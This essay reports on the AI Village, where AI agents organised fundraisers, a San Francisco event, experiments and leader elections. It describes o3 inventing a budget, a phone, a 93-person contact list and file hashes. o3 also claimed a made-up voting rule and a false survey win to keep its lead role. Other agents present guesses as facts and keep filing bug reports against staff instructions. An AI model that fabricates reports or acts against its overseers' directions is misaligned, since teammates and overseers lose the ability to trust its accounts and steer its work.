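Tekofsky warns against concluding that the newer models were worse at fundraising. The staff tried to run them for a similar number of hours but couldn't reproduce the audience. In 2025, most donations came from viewers who could talk to the agents in the chat, which was closed to viewers by 2026. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then, since many people were already using agents at work. Tekofsky thinks the 2026 agents performed more impressively, and points to their websites, promotional video and quiz.

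The approval rule probably made fundraising harder too. AI Digest describes approvals as slow, and in 2025 the agents could email newspapers and post on any site that allowed it. It's hard to say how much difference this made, because their earlier outreach to strangers was often clumsy. The choice of charity may also have mattered. GiveWell recommended both of the 2025 charities, which is a selling point on the EA Forum, whereas the agents' case for MSF there drew the complaint about relevance.

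For the same reasons, the totals can't show whether a team does better with a coordinator. The 2025 team raised more and had o3 giving directions for part of the time, but it also had a friendlier audience. The numbers are also small enough that one generous donor could change a total substantially. When Gemini described the 29-page website, the campaign had $360 from 15 donors. It finished with 17 donors, and the final $150, nearly 30% of its total, came in with the last two.

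## Directing others on invented facts: o3 and the San Francisco event

After the 2025 fundraiser, the staff let the agents choose their next goal, and the agents wanted to write an interactive story. The staff hinted that this was a little unambitious for a team of leading models, so the agents took an idea from Twitter and proposed adding a 100-person event to celebrate the story. They had about five weeks, or 48 hours of running time. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to a San Francisco park on 18 June 2025 to hear the story, a work of science fiction called "Resonance".

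o3 led the work for much of that time, and it repeatedly directed the others on the basis of things it had made up.

### How o3 came to lead

The agents needed little direction on the story. GPT-4.1 wrote a version in the chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures. Meanwhile, o3 looked for a venue. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that by 15 May it had found three rooms for hire at $460 to $920 and free rooms at the public library. When someone asked how the agents would pay, o3 mentioned "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith told the agents there was no such card, and they began talking about crowdfunding and ticket sales.

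They still ended up with an imaginary budget. In their recap, the staff blame o3 for inventing it. Binksmith put it at $2,000 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2025. That is close to the $1,984 the agents had just raised for charity, so one of them may have confused the two.

The agent o3 gave itself the title of "ops lead" (operations lead) without anyone putting it in charge. Binksmith thinks this happened while the agents were discussing their roles. From then on, o3 readily told the others what to do. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes this as an "almost default assumption of ownership", in which o3 was always the first to fill a gap and then insisted that the project had to run through it.

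The request counts fit this description. AI Digest's *o4-mini* has a chart from around 22 May showing o3 at a net +0.9 requests an hour, three times its average over its whole stay, and both Claude agents at −0.4. But the chart is based on very little data, and o4-mini's rate of +0.4 comes from a single request.

o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was in the Village for only two days, and it also tried to coordinate on invented facts. It asked its colleagues for status updates and announced that the draft of the story was about 4,500 words long. It had never opened the draft, and there was no single draft to open. Binksmith asked whether it had actually seen the document, and o4-mini admitted that it had presented assumptions as facts. Claude Opus 4 took its place the next day.

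o3's inventions survived the same treatment. Binksmith had denied the credit card at once, and viewers reminded the agents that they had no budget, but the agents went on looking at places they couldn't afford.

### One email in 26 days

The agents put a lot of work into comparing venues, ranking expensive places in spreadsheets and checking them for wheelchair access and audio equipment, but they contacted very few. Over 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, although finding a venue was its main task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Opus 4 sent four despite joining a week into the search.

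o3 also searched websites, so its emails don't fully measure its effort. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a model-written summary, o3 found a city building on 16 May that had 280 seats and required 30 days' notice. The event took place 33 days later, so an application on 16 May might have been in time. But o3 also needed to contact people to secure a venue, and it did so less than either of its helpers, even though it was responsible for the search.

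The venues the agents reached required permits, nonprofit status or more notice. Sonnet negotiated with one by email, then learned that it cost $7,500, more than the imaginary budget allowed. Opus 4 proposed a free room at the Oakland library. The library didn't reply, and Opus concluded that someone would have to phone.

None of the agents could speak or hear. Opus recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Sonnet emailed the staff asking them to make it. o3 said it would make the team's calls. Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a viewer offered to phone the library, then pointed out that the agents could book online.

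Sonnet got help because it admitted it had no phone. If it had believed o3, it would have had no reason to ask, and the call would have stayed on o3's to-do list. To check o3's claim, the others only had to ask for its number or the name of anyone it had spoken to.

Binksmith's tentative explanation is that o3 likes to sound professional. In the Village, finding something out can take a whole computer session, while a message saying it is being handled takes a few seconds to write. o3 wrote that it would phone people although, unlike most human organisers who write this, it had no phone.

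The model also invented facts outside the Village. Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates* reports that o3 made things up 33% of the time on PersonQA, one of OpenAI's own tests, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. The research group Transluce found that o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT, which is much like claiming to have a phone. The Village may have made the problem worse, though. Binksmith said that o3's inventions became more frequent over time, and he wasn't sure whether its memory file was compounding them.

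On 10 June, Binksmith told the agents to stop spending time on venues and instead pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park. This was a good decision, and the agents could have made it in May.

### The 93-person contact list

Sonnet made a sign-up form and started tweeting about the event. Then o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and a "personal alumni Slack", a chat group for former classmates that it could not have had.

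The other agents could have asked o3 for a link to the list or for the name of one person on it. They might also have wondered where the contacts had come from, since they had barely begun to invite anyone. Tekofsky's plausible theory of such inventions is that o3 often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, then forgot the data was fake after summarising its memory a few times. The staff compared the agents and found this habit only in o3, but Tekofsky doesn't trace the list itself to a placeholder.

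o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one with the name "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". This was probably the most damaging step. Sonnet should have searched for the list and reported that it wasn't there. Instead, the shared folder now contained a file with the right name and the right number in it, and an agent that saw only the name would take it as confirmation. Anyone who opened it would have found no contacts.

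The agents then noted the list in their memory files. An accurate note would have read something like "o3 mentions a list of 93 contacts; nobody has seen it." As Kozobarich describes, summaries tend to leave out that kind of doubt. Once every agent had a note about the list, they could all confirm it to each other, but all their notes were based on o3's claim. An agent could have discovered this by asking each colleague how it knew about the list.

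All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list. Tekofsky estimates that they lost more than eight hours, about a sixth of their time for the goal. During the search, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a string of characters computed from a file's contents and used to confirm that two copies are identical. Computing one requires the file, so the others could simply have asked o3 to send the files. Instead, the technical detail made it look as though o3 had already checked them.

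The agents kept searching for the list after several humans told them it had never existed. On 13 June, Binksmith wrote that their belief in the list was "categorically" incorrect and that one agent had probably hallucinated it before they all recorded it.

The model-written summary dates the search to about 3 June, but the staff place it after the venue hunt ended on 10 June. Binksmith's message fits the staff's order better. If the staff are right, the agents lost these four days in the last week before the event, when they most needed to invite people.

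Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, but the result contained only the agents themselves and the Village's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that also included three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets. At this point the agents could have counted the entries, which were far fewer than 93, or checked whether any of them was a person who might come to the event.

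After four days they gave up. On 16 June, Opus opened the responses to the real sign-up form and found that eight people had registered. This was the best check because it relied on actual registrations rather than an argument about a missing file.

When o3 gave its direction, three other agents dropped what they were doing and worked on the list for days. The list was therefore a great success by the usual measure of uptake. It would look the same as good leadership in AI Digest's counts of requests that agents carried out.

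### Who organised the parts that worked

The two Claude agents and humans did most of the useful organising. Sonnet made the form, ran the promotion on Twitter, and went to fix the form when a human said it was broken. o3 made a poster for the event that was a solid block of yellow, and it repeatedly shared links that didn't work because it had typed them from memory.

The staff provided someone to livestream the event but told the agents to find their own host. Opus emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Sonnet had meanwhile tweeted the request, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered first. Schiavo worked at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious. She recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that Sonnet replied within 15 minutes. It told her where in the park to go, when to arrive and what to do, including how the audience would vote at three points in the story.

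These instructions were clear and accurate, but Sonnet's organising also had gaps. Schiavo sent three more emails that afternoon and got no answer, because the agents had gone offline for the day. She went to the park without the story, and the slides reached her at 6:08pm, less than an hour before the start.

At the first vote, the audience chose a path leading to a slide that made no sense. Schiavo asked for help in the chat, and the agents edited the slides while everyone waited. AI Digest credits Claude Opus with the correction, whereas Schiavo remembers Claude Sonnet as the most helpful agent at that point.

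Schiavo, who hosted the event, calls o3 "a bit of a bossy boots". It kept offering to phone her or to go to the park and read the story itself, and at one point it insisted that it had a cell phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao. The name was a pseudonym. The agents had chosen pseudonyms after a viewer suggested that venues might be ignoring emails signed by an AI model, and the other agents had started calling o3 Olivia in the chat.

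The event drew 23 guests, well short of 100, and the agents were only partly responsible for that turnout. Many guests were friends or colleagues of Schiavo, or other people interested in AI safety, although one said they had flown in from Texas. The event might not have happened if the staff hadn't told the agents to use a park.

### Whether a Claude would have led the search better

The staff suspect that the search for a venue would have gone "a lot better" with a Claude in charge. Binksmith said in the interview that if he wanted to get things done, he would fill the Village with four copies of Opus 4, because the Claude agents were the most reliable and didn't hallucinate the way o3 did.

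Decent evidence supports this view. Both Claudes emailed more venues than o3, and Opus suggested a free venue. They also knew they couldn't make phone calls. Knowing its own limits matters a great deal in a leader, because the others plan around what it says it can do.

But the Claudes were hardly sceptical. Sonnet negotiated for a room without having any money and created the empty file, and Opus compiled a mailing list of its own colleagues. The Claudes were better at judging their own abilities than at questioning o3's claims. If a Claude had led the group, they might not have needed to question so much, but o3 would still have been in the chat and could have announced a budget.

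Claudes also made things up in later events. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained errors or inventions. The false claims about Heifer International and the benefits tool began with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other Claudes repeated them, so a Claude can also mislead a whole group. Still, the Claudes mostly exaggerated their achievements to outsiders, whereas o3 invented money, a phone and a list of guests that its own team then tried to use.

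A Claude would have faced the same obstacles. It would have had no money or legal status, and many services require a phone number to open an account. A Claude-led search would probably have failed sooner, with the agents asking the staff for help or settling on a park in May. That would have been much better than what happened, though the agents still would not have found a venue.

The staff never tested their view. They ran the event once, with one copy of each model. Tekofsky says they repeated a few goals with a single agent, which usually did about as well as the whole group, but doesn't say whether the event was one of them. Testing the view properly would require running the search several times, with o3 leading in some runs and a Claude in others.

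The Village organised another event in San Francisco in June 2026, but it doesn't settle the question. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, the staff assigned Schiavo to help from the start. She offered the agents two venues on the first day, and they chose one, so Claude Opus 4.8, which did a lot of the organising, never had to search for a venue. Fifteen people came, out of more than 70 who had said they would.

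### The vote on o3 and its removal

At the end of the event season, viewers suggested that the agents vote on whether o3 should stay as leader. Opus voted for a change and Sonnet voted to keep o3. Gemini was stuck in a computer session and didn't vote. o3 declared that it would stay because the stated rules counted a missing vote in favour of the current leader, but nobody had stated any such rules.

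The agents then asked the public. Without looking at the responses, o3 announced that it had won. Sonnet read them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

Sonnet had spent days helping to search for a list that didn't exist, but it exposed this claim as soon as it checked. This may be because anyone could open the survey's results page and see the real total, while there was always somewhere else to look for the missing list.

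Binksmith wasn't sure whether o3 was lying to stay in power. Both inventions favoured it, but o3 also made up plenty of things that did it no good, and a rule about missing votes is the kind of businesslike detail it tended to produce. Tekofsky had not found o3 expressing an intention to lie, but notes that many of its falsehoods were convenient.

Losing the vote didn't change o3 much. It later insisted that it owned Opus's survey account, and it invented sales for its merchandise store. In several later goals it neglected the task and kept spreadsheets instead. It did have some successes, including winning the Village's debate competition that summer.

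o3's reputation eventually misled the staff too. Tekofsky recounts in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the agents asked for help finding a spreadsheet o3 had made. The staff couldn't find it and assumed it was another 93-person list. The spreadsheet did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it.

During a week of "therapy" for the agents' bad habits, o3 named the reminder it would like from its teammates: "Ground-truth check—can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?" AI Digest quotes this as a sign of self-awareness. The other agents should have asked the same question about the contact list. But o3 was referring to software faults, and Tekofsky reports that it kept spreading false information for months.

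The staff removed o3 for this at the end of November 2025, more than five months after the event. o3 spent its last afternoon checking its email and rebuilding an archive of files to hand over to the other agents. In Indy Trendy's *Bot on earth?*, a reposted newspaper feature, Binksmith says newer models haven't claimed to have things like a personal phone.

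## Organising by forms, trackers and rules

An agent in the Village could also take charge without giving orders, by drafting something that the others followed or filled in, such as a timetable, a form or a list of faults. The agents organised several projects this way between June and October 2025, and most of them produced far more paperwork than results.

### A calendar of leaders

o3 lost its position in June 2025 as a result of the public survey. AI Digest reports that most responses favoured rotating the job, and the rest were scattered among individual agents. o3 then drew up the calendar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed for a week each by Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself, which would have been back in charge by mid-July. A poem from that week, apparently o3's farewell to the job, includes the phrase "crowned the memo as my throne".

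AI Digest mentions no powers that came with being leader, and the role had no obvious effect on what followed. Sonnet spent part of its first two days helping Gemini, which had tweeted its own password and been suspended from Twitter. The agents also looked for a new project, and each proposed three small programs. They voted for a tool to schedule meetings across time zones, but a viewer pointed out that many already existed. Sonnet then began a survey to find out what people wanted.

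On 26 June the staff started the merchandise contest, in which every agent worked for itself, so there was no joint work to lead. Opus 4's turn should have come a few days later, but AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* lists only four requests from that agent in 220 hours, so it probably never led anyone. The timeline doesn't mention the rotation again, and the scheme seems to have lasted two days.

### The Global Data Mosaic

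In mid-August the agents had three free days, and the staff told them to think about a new tool that would let them ask humans to do things in the physical world. They came up with the Global Data Mosaic.

The accounts differ on who proposed what. According to Kozobarich, Opus 4 suggested a collective artwork that a satellite could see, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. In the model-written summary from AI Digest, o3 proposed the scavenger hunt, Opus 4 wanted a time capsule, and the agents first settled on asking people for a single photo. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same discussion. The agents kept almost every idea and seem to have dropped only Sonnet's cookbook. The final design included time capsules buried around the world, a story passed between continents, environmental measurements, surveys of civic infrastructure and a schedule that followed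 the sun across 24 time zones.

o3 immediately started on a flowchart. It planned an analytics dashboard, three datasets, automatically generated location codes and a way to submit data by email if the form failed. Kozobarich says the project reached this size in five minutes.

The next day o3 built the form, and other agents prepared to process what people would enter. Sonnet wrote documentation and code and designed a dashboard, and Opus 4 made another dashboard. Nobody appears to have assigned these jobs, which followed from the design. All this work depended on the form, which only o3 could open. When a staff member finally posted a working link, most of the agents couldn't type in the form.

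The only human contribution in AI Digest's account is a photo of a garden, which Gemini requested separately to test the new tool. The agents had announced a launch for 20 August, but the staff gave them a different goal on the 18th. The agents should have asked one person to send one photo through the form before building anything else.

### Debates and bug reports

The debate week in early September started much better. The staff told the agents to form two teams, with one agent as judge, and the agents used the Asian Parliamentary format, in which each speaker has a fixed role and place in the order. They finished ten debates in four days, according to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*. Tekofsky reports in *The AI Village in Numbers* that o3 won the most. Debating may suit o3 because it rewards a confident case and requires no practical work afterwards,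 such as booking a venue.

The agents' timing rule gave a speaker 30 seconds to begin, which is very little for an agent that may be in the middle of a computer session. Opus 4 missed the deadline by 14 seconds, forfeited its speech and lost the debate for its team. It then backed a change to 60 seconds. Others forfeited because they were preparing documents on their computers while the debate took place in the chat.

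Then the agents turned to cataloguing bugs. Gemini had been complaining about faulty software since the merchandise contest, and according to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, this inspired o3 to start a tracking document. On 3 September Binksmith told the agents to get back to debating and to have "a very strong prior on operator error". By the end of the week they had stopped debating and were testing each other's bugs and writing memos about them.

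This part comes from a model-written summary, but Opus 4's records support it. Its memory file contains Binksmith's instructions, including "NO bug reporting". Opus 4's last five recorded computer sessions, on 4 and 5 September, were all about bugs. One is titled "Document auth failure bug using template" and another "Add bugs B-010+ to tracker". Opus 4 also filed the help desk's failure to answer its emails as bug B-009. The template probably helped to keep the bug reporting going, since it gave an agent something obvious to do next when it couldn't log in.

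Tekofsky has a good explanation for why the staff's corrections had so little effect. An agent that has noted 37 software errors in its memory expects the next misclick to be a software error too, and a human's message that the software is fine adds only one line of evidence against that. A shared tracker would make this worse, because each agent also reads the errors that the others have recorded.

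After two days of testing, the agents couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 concluded that this strongly supported what Binksmith had already told them in one message. The figure is weaker evidence than that, since an agent that repeats a colleague's mistake will "reproduce" the bug, and a real fault on one computer may not appear on another. Opus 4 did have a login problem, which a staff member had to fix by signing it in.

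### An experiment without its conditions

On 8 September the staff gave the agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how much people trust AI recommendations. GPT-5, which had joined in August, summarised ideas from Gemini and Opus 4.1 and then proposed a full plan. Tekofsky says it won the others over through "the sheer power of using the most words so far". GPT-4.1 had written even more in the spring without leading anyone, but GPT-5's message contained a plan that the other agents could carry out.

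Opus 4.1 took over the plan and enlarged it. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a 3×3×2 design, in which the agents wanted to vary three things, two in three ways and one in two ways, giving 18 combinations. With five scenarios for each combination, they needed 90 versions of the material, which must be the "90 experimental conditions" in Tekofsky's account. Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per combination.

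Sonnet then made sign-up forms for sessions run by made-up human researchers in made-up rooms. In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says the agents tend to do what a human in their position would do, and that they had designed a study for a university. A university team would calculate a sample size, book rooms and pay people, but the agents had no rooms or money.

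On the fourth day the staff told them to stop documenting bugs and run something they could carry out. The staff also made them drop their promises of payment, confidentiality and ethics approval.

The division of labour was loose. Grok 4 was supposed to prepare the material for participants, but Opus 4.1 took over this job as well, and by the eighth day Grok was playing a game. GPT-5 built its own survey but never showed it to anyone. Tekofsky thinks it made a lot more sense than Opus 4.1's, although it still promised payment and an ethics board. Opus 4.1's survey became the official one, but the agents had to work out whose account it was in before the staff could pay to lift a limit of ten responses.

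Sonnet did most of the recruiting. It sent a large batch of emails, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. The staff had reminded the agents about both methods. Thirty-nine people responded, under a third of the target.

On the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found that it had never assigned anyone to a condition, so the agents had no groups to compare. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which was meant to sort people into groups, but Opus 4.1 hadn't built the sorting. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports that Opus 4.1 had written an analysis pipeline with 17 functions while the other agents were struggling to recruit participants.

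Opus 4.1, Sonnet and Gemini had tested the survey beforehand, but apparently they checked that it opened and accepted answers, not that people with different birth years saw different things. A simple comparison of two groups would have been easier to build and check, and 39 people would have given them about 20 per group.

### o3's and GPT-5's spreadsheets

GPT-5 did little to carry out the plan it had proposed. It spent nearly the whole fortnight helping o3 with the bug tracker, which grew to 26 entries. The last major finding was that Google Drive links stop working after their sixth use, and o3 drew a graph to show this. Links were failing, but Tekofsky thinks the agents were damaging the addresses when they shortened their memory files, and that o3 had invented the counting. If so, working on the tracker kept the agents collecting evidence against Google when they should have checked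 their own notes.

o3 had neglected other goals in the same way. Tekofsky mentions a master spreadsheet with 856 rows. During the games week in August, when the agents were supposed to complete as many online games as they could, o3 searched for a spreadsheet from 15 August instead. This was the "Environment Matrix", the file that o3 had forgotten to name and the staff took for another invention. AI Digest's summary of the Mosaic describes it as a table of browser settings, which o3 made to work out why its colleagues couldn't type in the form. So o3 gave up a week of games to look for a table about a form that nobody had filled in.

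AI Digest dates this search to Days 132–143, which can't be right, since 15 August was Day 136. The summary probably merges it with an earlier search through old versions of a benchmark spreadsheet.

Some of the records o3 cited did not exist. In June 2025 it told a viewer that the team had tracked "Mind/Body/Voice metrics since March" and improved its speed by 18%, but the Village only started in April. When people pressed o3 for the document, it said the only copy was in its private drafts.

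GPT-5 also began its first goal with a spreadsheet, and its habit lasted longer. AI Digest's *GPT-5* describes it collecting screenshots, file hashes and archived web pages as proof of its work, until Binksmith intervened and it agreed that its "evidence discipline" had become "overbearing". From August 2026 it issued certificates that chapters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's serial novels were online, then checked the certificates. On 20 November 2026 its five latest computer sessions, started about ten minutes apart, were all titled "Win Dual‑Gate; publish TRIPLE_OK; start polling". Dual-Gate is its own procedure for logging in to Gmail.

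GPT-5 mostly imposed this on itself. In AI Digest's chart of 16 models, it receives 0.2 more requests an hour than it makes. o3 pulled other agents into its tracking, so its records took more of the group's effort.

### How organising multiplies work

Kozobarich argues that projects like the Mosaic fail through gradual additions. A scavenger hunt needs locations, which may lead someone to want data about them, and then a dashboard to display the data. Each step makes sense to the agent that takes it, but nobody asks whether the project still serves its purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the habit as "locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

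Agents outside the Village also do this. Kozobarich cites an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, who had AI agents write a constitution to guide them in recommending policies. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time on procedure than on policy. They warned each other about getting bogged down in process but carried on.

Praise makes it harder to stop, because a group that likes every idea ends up keeping them all. During the Mosaic brainstorm the agents called each other's ideas "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived". Tekofsky recalls giving the Village an instruction while the agents were busy with something else. All ten agreed it was a great idea and changed direction at once. Whoever writes the first plan can therefore win agreement easily, but learns nothing from it.

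In the Mosaic, no agent was responsible for the overall result. Each had a component, and none was responsible for getting a photo from a human. This was less true of the experiment, where Opus 4.1 designed the survey, ran it and analysed the data, but still left out the conditions. Nobody checked the survey against the plan, which the agents who tested it could have done without being responsible for the result. In the 2026 fundraiser, the agents likewise had plenty of checks on their donation total but no good check on their record.

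A single agent can also overplan. During a later project to reduce poverty, Opus 4.1 built analytics dashboards before it had anything to analyse. But in a group, each unnecessary document also takes up the time of the agents who read it, test its link and add a section. This may be why single agents did about as well as the group in the staff's reruns.

Telling the agents to write fewer documents didn't solve this. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that in an early season he pointed out to the agents that they could type into the chat instead of sharing Google Docs. They agreed to ban Google Docs, then started writing files in LibreOffice on their own computers, where the others couldn't open them.

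### Therapy week

At the end of September the staff asked the agents to give each other therapy for their recurring problems. Within minutes o3 proposed that each agent name a recurring snag, a nudge that would help and a strength to lean on, and that they combine the answers in a "Mutual-Aid Playbook".

AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* reports that several agents edited the Playbook at once and corrupted it. Gemini, which usually blamed the platform, this time blamed poor coordination, and the agents agreed that only one of them should edit at a time. They still lost and restored the Playbook several times. GPT-5 spent all five days trying to finish a personality test, which had been the previous week's goal.

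The coaching went better. On the first day Grok 4 got stuck and pressed the Enter key more than 20 times. Opus 4.1 told it to stop, gave it the coordinates of a button to click instead and reminded it that this was "exactly the persistence pattern we identified". Grok stopped. The next day Gemini posted 11 messages in 17 minutes saying it was waiting for GPT-5. Opus 4.1 asked what it could do instead of waiting, and Gemini stopped.

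Neither agent needed the Playbook for this, since a chat message was enough. But o3's questions had been useful, because Grok had described its habit of repeating failed attempts in its answers. Opus 4.1 could therefore cite Grok's own description, which is easier to accept than a stranger's criticism.

Later in the week, after Binksmith had moved the discussion out of documents and into the chat, the agents agreed on a "2-action rule", under which an agent should try something else if an action fails twice with the same result. This is a much better procedure than a bug tracker, which always has room for another row. The rule fits in one line of a memory file and gives an agent a reason to stop, which Kozobarich thinks agents badly lack. The longer time limit in the debates and the single-editor rule also each removed a specific obstacle without creating much new work.

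It is unclear how much the therapy changed. AI Digest's summary claims "measurable behavioral improvements", but nobody seems to have counted the loops before and after, and Grok fell into the same loop dozens more times that week. The summary's best example is Gemini, which stayed silent for more than 175 minutes on the last day, nearly all of its working hours. This spared the other agents its messages, but it doesn't show that Gemini got anything done.

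A case from 2026 is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary it believed was working against it through the system. A year earlier the staff had talked it out of a similar belief themselves. This time they asked the other agents to help, over the chat and, if Gemini asked, by taking control of its computer. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, this took nine minutes.

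## When the agents had an official leader

For most of the Village's history, no agent had a recognised right to direct the others. There were two clear exceptions, both in 2026. The agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as their leader in January, and in June the staff told the agents in #best to follow a model that those agents had trained to lead. DeepSeek-V3.2 left most of the organising to its colleagues, while the trained model handed out nearly every task itself.

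### The election of January 2026

On Monday 5 January, Day 279, Binksmith gave the agents the goal "Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!" The instruction let the winner choose the goal, but it didn't specify how the agents should vote or whether the leader could also assign the work.

Several Claude and Gemini agents immediately proposed voting procedures and platforms for the candidates. GPT-5 drew up a timetable with a ballot on Google Forms, as AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes, but never published the form. The agents waited past a 10:35 deadline and gave up at 11:25, when more than a third of their four-hour day had passed.

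Until then GPT-5 had more control over the election than any candidate, because the others were all waiting for its form. An agent that volunteers to run a procedure can delay everyone this way without giving orders. DeepSeek also ended up waiting for GPT-5 in a forecasting project. According to AI Digest, it wrote programs that would start as soon as GPT-5 posted the link to a tracker, but GPT-5 never posted it.

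The agents then held an approval vote in the chat, in which each voter names every candidate it finds acceptable. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. Approval voting only separates candidates if voters reject some of them, and these agents rarely reject anything. In a runoff among the three, where each agent had to pick one, DeepSeek won with seven of the eight votes.

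Either the agents had a clear preference that the tie didn't show, or the later voters copied the earlier ones, whose votes they could read in the chat. The runoff had only eight votes, so at least one agent from the first round didn't take part.

As leader, DeepSeek chose to make an interactive fiction game, a story in which the reader decides what happens next. This was a reasonable choice because DeepSeek can't process images.

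On Tuesday the agents' instructions still told them to elect a leader, and they wondered whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 declared that the group had elected DeepSeek for the week. This was the sensible reading, since the goal mentioned "this week's goal", and it saved the agents another morning of voting. The others went along with it, even though GPT-5.1 held no office and nobody had asked it to interpret the rules.

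The ruling lasted three days. On Friday, before a weekly term would have ended, the agents voted again, and DeepSeek, the incumbent, won 9–0. The result is weak evidence of how well DeepSeek had led, because even its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for it.

### Who repaired the game

The agents built the game on Monday and spent the next three days repairing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had put the files in an archive that only it could open. Once the others got access to them, they found syntax errors, duplicate scenes, missing content and links that led nowhere.

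They needed four repairs. The first restored a missing scene but created new dead ends. The second removed the dead ends but broke the story's endings. The third fixed the endings but included backup files and other leftovers from development, which the fourth removed.

Claude Opus 4.5 took each version of the game through testing. It also wrote six scenes from scratch when the backups turned out to contain only descriptions of the files. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote programs to check the game, and several agents reported that it had no broken links, but the next tester would find some. Opus 4.5 seems to have done most of the work that had to be repeated for each version, which was announcing that it was ready, getting the others to test it and starting again when it failed.

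In AI Digest's account, DeepSeek's main contributions were choosing the game and announcing, half an hour before the deadline, that it was "DEPLOYED AND SIGNED-OFF". Nothing suggests that DeepSeek put Opus 4.5 in charge of the repairs. The agents had elected it to decide what to do, but any of them could still take charge of getting the work done.

This rests on a single summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no count of who asked whom for what. The summary calls another Claude agent the "debugging hero", so some favouritism is possible. However, it is also quite critical of the Village's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, which spent a whole day trying to package an archive and ended its session too early nine times. A bigger problem is that Opus 4.5 could look more central than it was if it announced more of its work in the chat.

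After Friday's vote, DeepSeek chose a second goal, building a knowledge base about the Village. The agents merged 40 entries covering Days 268 to 283. The finished archive was on DeepSeek's computer, where nobody else could reach it.

The agents first tried to download the file through a web server, but couldn't because their machines were separate. DeepSeek couldn't upload it to Google Drive because it can't see a screen. It then converted the file into text and began to post it in the chat in 12 parts, but the first part was too long and the chat cut it off. Several other agents had programs ready to reassemble the parts and were still waiting at the end of the day.

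A leader would naturally keep the final copy, but DeepSeek was the agent least able to hand it over. DeepSeek should have asked a colleague with a working browser to do the merging.

### Training a leader

The second experiment began on 26 May 2026, when the agents in #best set out to fine-tune the manager GPT-5.5 had described, one without a vision. Claude Opus 4.7 was in charge of the training.

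Fine-tuning trains a model on examples that each pair a situation with the reply the trainers want. The training software adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that reply more likely. After enough examples, the model tends to reply similarly in situations it hasn't seen. The agents used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. It leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

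AI Village estimates that even a simple new behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands of examples. The agents started with 35, and their later sets had at most 89.

A few dozen examples can teach a model a tone of voice but not a skill it lacks. The leader also had to operate the Village's software, but the agents' first examples covered only coordination. According to AI Digest, the first version spent its short time in the Village working out what to click and never found the command for posting in the chat. Opus 4.7 then realised that the examples looked nothing like the long prompts, tool descriptions and event logs that an agent in the Village receives.

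By the end of the second day the agents had reached version 13. They reluctantly but unanimously chose version 10, which had the best scores and a known fault in its training data. GPT-5.5 insisted that their email to the staff mention the fault.

On the third day, version 10 gave one coherent reply, then started posting the raw text of its commands in the chat, where they did nothing. AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* reports that it sent the staff the same plea for help eight times in three minutes. Some of the training examples contained commands written out as text, and the model had learned to write them but not to use them.

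The agents considered going back to version 8, but 34 of its examples had the same fault. Binksmith then told them to stop training small models and use Kimi K2.6. Opus 4.7 had chosen a small model on the first morning, and the agents kept to that choice through about a dozen training runs and two failed deployments, until the staff overruled it. The larger model that Gemini 3.5 Flash had suggested might have failed too, but the other agents should have reconsidered it after the repeated failures.

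Kimi could already navigate the Village, so the agents only had to teach it to behave as a leader. They gave Kimi instructions describing the leader they wanted and recorded its replies. They then trained a copy of Kimi on those replies, so the copy would behave like that leader without the instructions.

The sources differ on how many replies they used. AI Village counts 22 unique examples, while the model-written summary lists two versions named "v4-curated56" and "v7-aug-64", which suggests 56 and 64. Both sources could be right, since "aug" probably stands for augmentation, which means making extra examples by varying existing ones. The numbers could also refer to a training setting, so the staff's count is safer than a guess based on file names.

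There were only 22 examples, so the agents could perhaps have put them all in the leader's prompt instead of training a model, as the staff point out. But they note that a trained model is cheaper to run, because its prompt is shorter, and less likely to go wrong when other parts of the prompt contradict the examples.

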